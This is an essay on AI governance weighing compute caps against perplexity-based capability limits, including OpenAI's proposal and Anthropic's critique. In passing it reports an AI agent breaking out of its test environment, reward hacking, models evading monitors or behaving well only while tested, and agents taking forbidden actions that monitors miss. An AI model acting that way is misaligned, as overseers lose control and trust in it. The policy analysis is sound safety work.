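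The main problem with a compute cap is that developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a developer using the same amount of compute a year later could reach a level of performance that would have taken 2.8 times as much at the start.

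The table applies that rate to a cap of 10²⁴ operations:

| Years after the cap starts | Run of today's kind that a capped run would match | Operations needed to match today's 10²⁴ | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 21 months |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²² | 80 days |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 10 days |

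After five years, a run at the legal cap would match one that takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations today. The unmonitored cluster that now needs five years to match a run at the cap would then need ten days. Ho and colleagues' range of rates implies a five-year gain of between about 20-fold and about 4,000-fold.

The example may overstate the problem for a cap this low. Researchers at MIT found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from a few changes that help large models far more than small ones. A strict cap would also allow fewer of the large experiments that lead to improvements. The institute's draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, because the institute expected that this research would otherwise weaken the cap.

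Recent evidence suggests that progress has not slowed. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a Chinese newswire report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the figure includes the later stages of training. Most of that year's Claude models therefore fall below California's threshold for a frontier model.

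The disclosure is a problem for treaties that depend on finding large clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposed agreement that would have developers publish their algorithmic advances. Publication is supposed to be safe under the plan because governments would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit those advances. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller and less visible clusters become dangerous sooner. A commenter on the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and guesses that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that this year's improvements would cut that to 10²⁶. A threefold efficiency gain in a year would be close to the long-run rate.

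Developers can also improve a model's performance after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and their scores rise as they use more compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters that took 10²⁵ operations to train, writing a million tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a fifty-millionth of the training compute, so a cap on training compute would miss a great deal of extra reasoning. However, the compute needed for each further gain grows. Charts of these scores usually have a logarithmic compute axis, on which a straight line means that each gain takes several times more compute than the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* also cautions that such a chart can't show whether OpenAI's o1 was doing much better than brute force, though brute force may be enough for an attacker with a large budget.

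Copying also breaks the link between training compute and danger. A finished model can be copied with almost no compute, so someone who steals a model's parameters, or downloads an open model, gets the result of 10²⁵ operations without performing any of them. CO2 emissions have no equivalent, because each tonne a country emits adds exactly one tonne to the world's total.

### The proposal to limit capability

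Limiting what a model can do would avoid some of these problems, because a cap on capability applies no matter how little compute the developer used. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow.

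Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its test environment, and that the pause hurt the company competitively. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

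As a measure of capability, they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also known as the pretraining loss:

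log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions lower the log-perplexity, which would be 0.69 if the model always gave that token a probability of 50%.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's essay. The last column converts them into a typical probability for the right token, assuming natural logarithms:

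| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what the capabilities in the last row will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them yet. The best argument for his general measure of progress is that it might give some warning of a danger nobody has thought of, whereas a test for bioweapons knowledge can detect only that. He wants companies to commit to a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

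There may not be much time to negotiate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note from the AI evaluation group METR, finds that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to the range in the last row would take around three years at the old rate, but five or six months at the new one.

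Some of that acceleration could be an artefact of the test text, which came from OpenAI's own code, because newer models get more training on code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that Toby Ord suspects this, though its author doubts it. Similar measurements on open models suggest that the choice of text doesn't matter much, but that may not hold for OpenAI's data.

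### What perplexity leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures. But he thinks a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for success.

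Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

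A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A regulator who wants to keep dangerous models from appearing needs an upper bound on capability, but Kaplan, as quoted by Faisal, says loss tends to set only a lower one.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan here. *Don't Worry About the Vase* observes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

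Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would keep improving under such a limit. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and used linear regression to predict each one's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A perplexity cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Over three years under a fixed cap, scores would rise by about 21 points, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o3 in Kaplan's figures. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap made companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

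A cap on pretraining would give companies a strong reason to turn to reinforcement learning, since it would be one of the few ways left to get ahead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. A model that learns from rewards can find ways to earn them that its developers didn't intend. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train the next model.

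A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero whenever a Z appears. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler versions would be harder to distinguish from ordinary design choices, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

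Even honest companies can get different numbers for equally good predictions. Suppose the values of −ln(p) for a passage add up to 90 for each of two models. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other splits it into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside Pachocki's danger range. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would easily fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could readily build a shared test set.

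Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures. According to Faisal, these are a capability score taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two track the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they are harder to define, and companies would have to give outside auditors access to verify them.

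### Thresholds and shared totals

A better measure of capability still wouldn't produce a budget. A limit of 0.70 on log-perplexity applies to each model separately, as a speed limit applies to each car, and doesn't restrict how many models reach it. Dividing it into 0.07 for each of ten companies would be meaningless, and a company that stays well clear of the limit doesn't allow the others to go past it.

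The number of models matters for a risk ceiling because the risks from separate models can add up. Governments could cap how many models may reach the limit and issue permits, which could be divided up. But choosing the right number would require knowing the risk from each model, which nobody can estimate well.

A total for compute can be divided, but there is no established way to derive that total from a limit on risk. For CO2, the TCRE converts a temperature limit into a total for emissions. The AI equivalent would be a coefficient, in probability of catastrophe per 10²⁵ operations, which nobody has measured. It would also change over time. If danger depends on what a model can do, and the compute needed for the same capability halves every eight months, a coefficient measured perfectly in 2026 could be wrong by a factor of about 20 by 2029. By contrast, the middle of the IPCC's range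 for the TCRE has stayed the same since 2013.

A government could compensate for algorithmic progress by shrinking the compute budget. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the budget would have to fall by about 65% a year. Companies that had paid for their allowances would fight the cuts, and they could fairly argue that the rate of algorithmic progress is disputed.

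### Evidence that could supply a coefficient

The link from compute to capability is the easier half to measure. Researchers could use one year's methods to train a series of increasingly large models, test each for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and then repeat this with the next year's methods. The first series would show how steeply the abilities rise with compute, and the second would show how much the new methods changed that relationship. Companies already do something similar for perplexity, which follows smooth trends, but specific abilities are less predictable. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

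Linking capability to harm requires evidence from outside the laboratory. For cyberattacks, investigators could record which models attackers used and compare the damage before and after each release. For a loss of control, near misses are probably the best substitute for disasters, much as aircraft engineers estimate the odds of a crash by testing parts that fail often. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. If many companies reported how often their agents took forbidden actions and how many of those actions monitors missed, researchers could see whether the rate of uncaught actions rises with capability.

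Such data would give a coefficient for uncaught misbehaviour, and converting it into one for catastrophe would still require guessing how often a small failure turns into a large one. A model that can detect a test may also behave well until the stakes are high, in which case the near misses would stop just as the danger grew. The data could still show whether risk was rising or falling, which a government needs to know before it loosens a limit.

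### The case for a rough measure

Larsen and colleagues accept nearly every objection to a perplexity limit but still support one. They think AI companies should slow down now because neither their safety methods nor their security is good enough, so it matters less that perplexity can't identify the exact point of danger. People could improve a first standard once they saw how companies were gaming it. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a standard that also limited progress in pretraining algorithms. Otherwise, companies would accumulate discoveries they weren't allowed to use, and a company that broke the agreement, or a thief, could use them to catch up very quickly.

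Whether a limit on training compute is worthwhile depends on how much time it gains and how fast developers catch up afterwards. If it delays dangerous models by a year and safety researchers use the year well, some rapid progress afterwards may be acceptable. If the researchers learn little in that time, the same models still arrive, but closer together and with less warning before each new one.

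A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase argues that perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. That is right about pretraining. But a government can check compute from outside, by counting chips and measuring electricity, while measuring perplexity requires access to the model. Companies that already let auditors in could agree to limits based on perplexity, but rival governments would probably have to start with compute.

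The argument for using a rough proxy rather than none, whether compute or capability, is strongest when the threshold is temporary. If a harmless model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer does some unnecessary testing, and if a dangerous model falls below it, the Commission can designate that model separately. A tradable allowance is harder to correct, because a company that stays within its share can treat the risk it creates as already approved.
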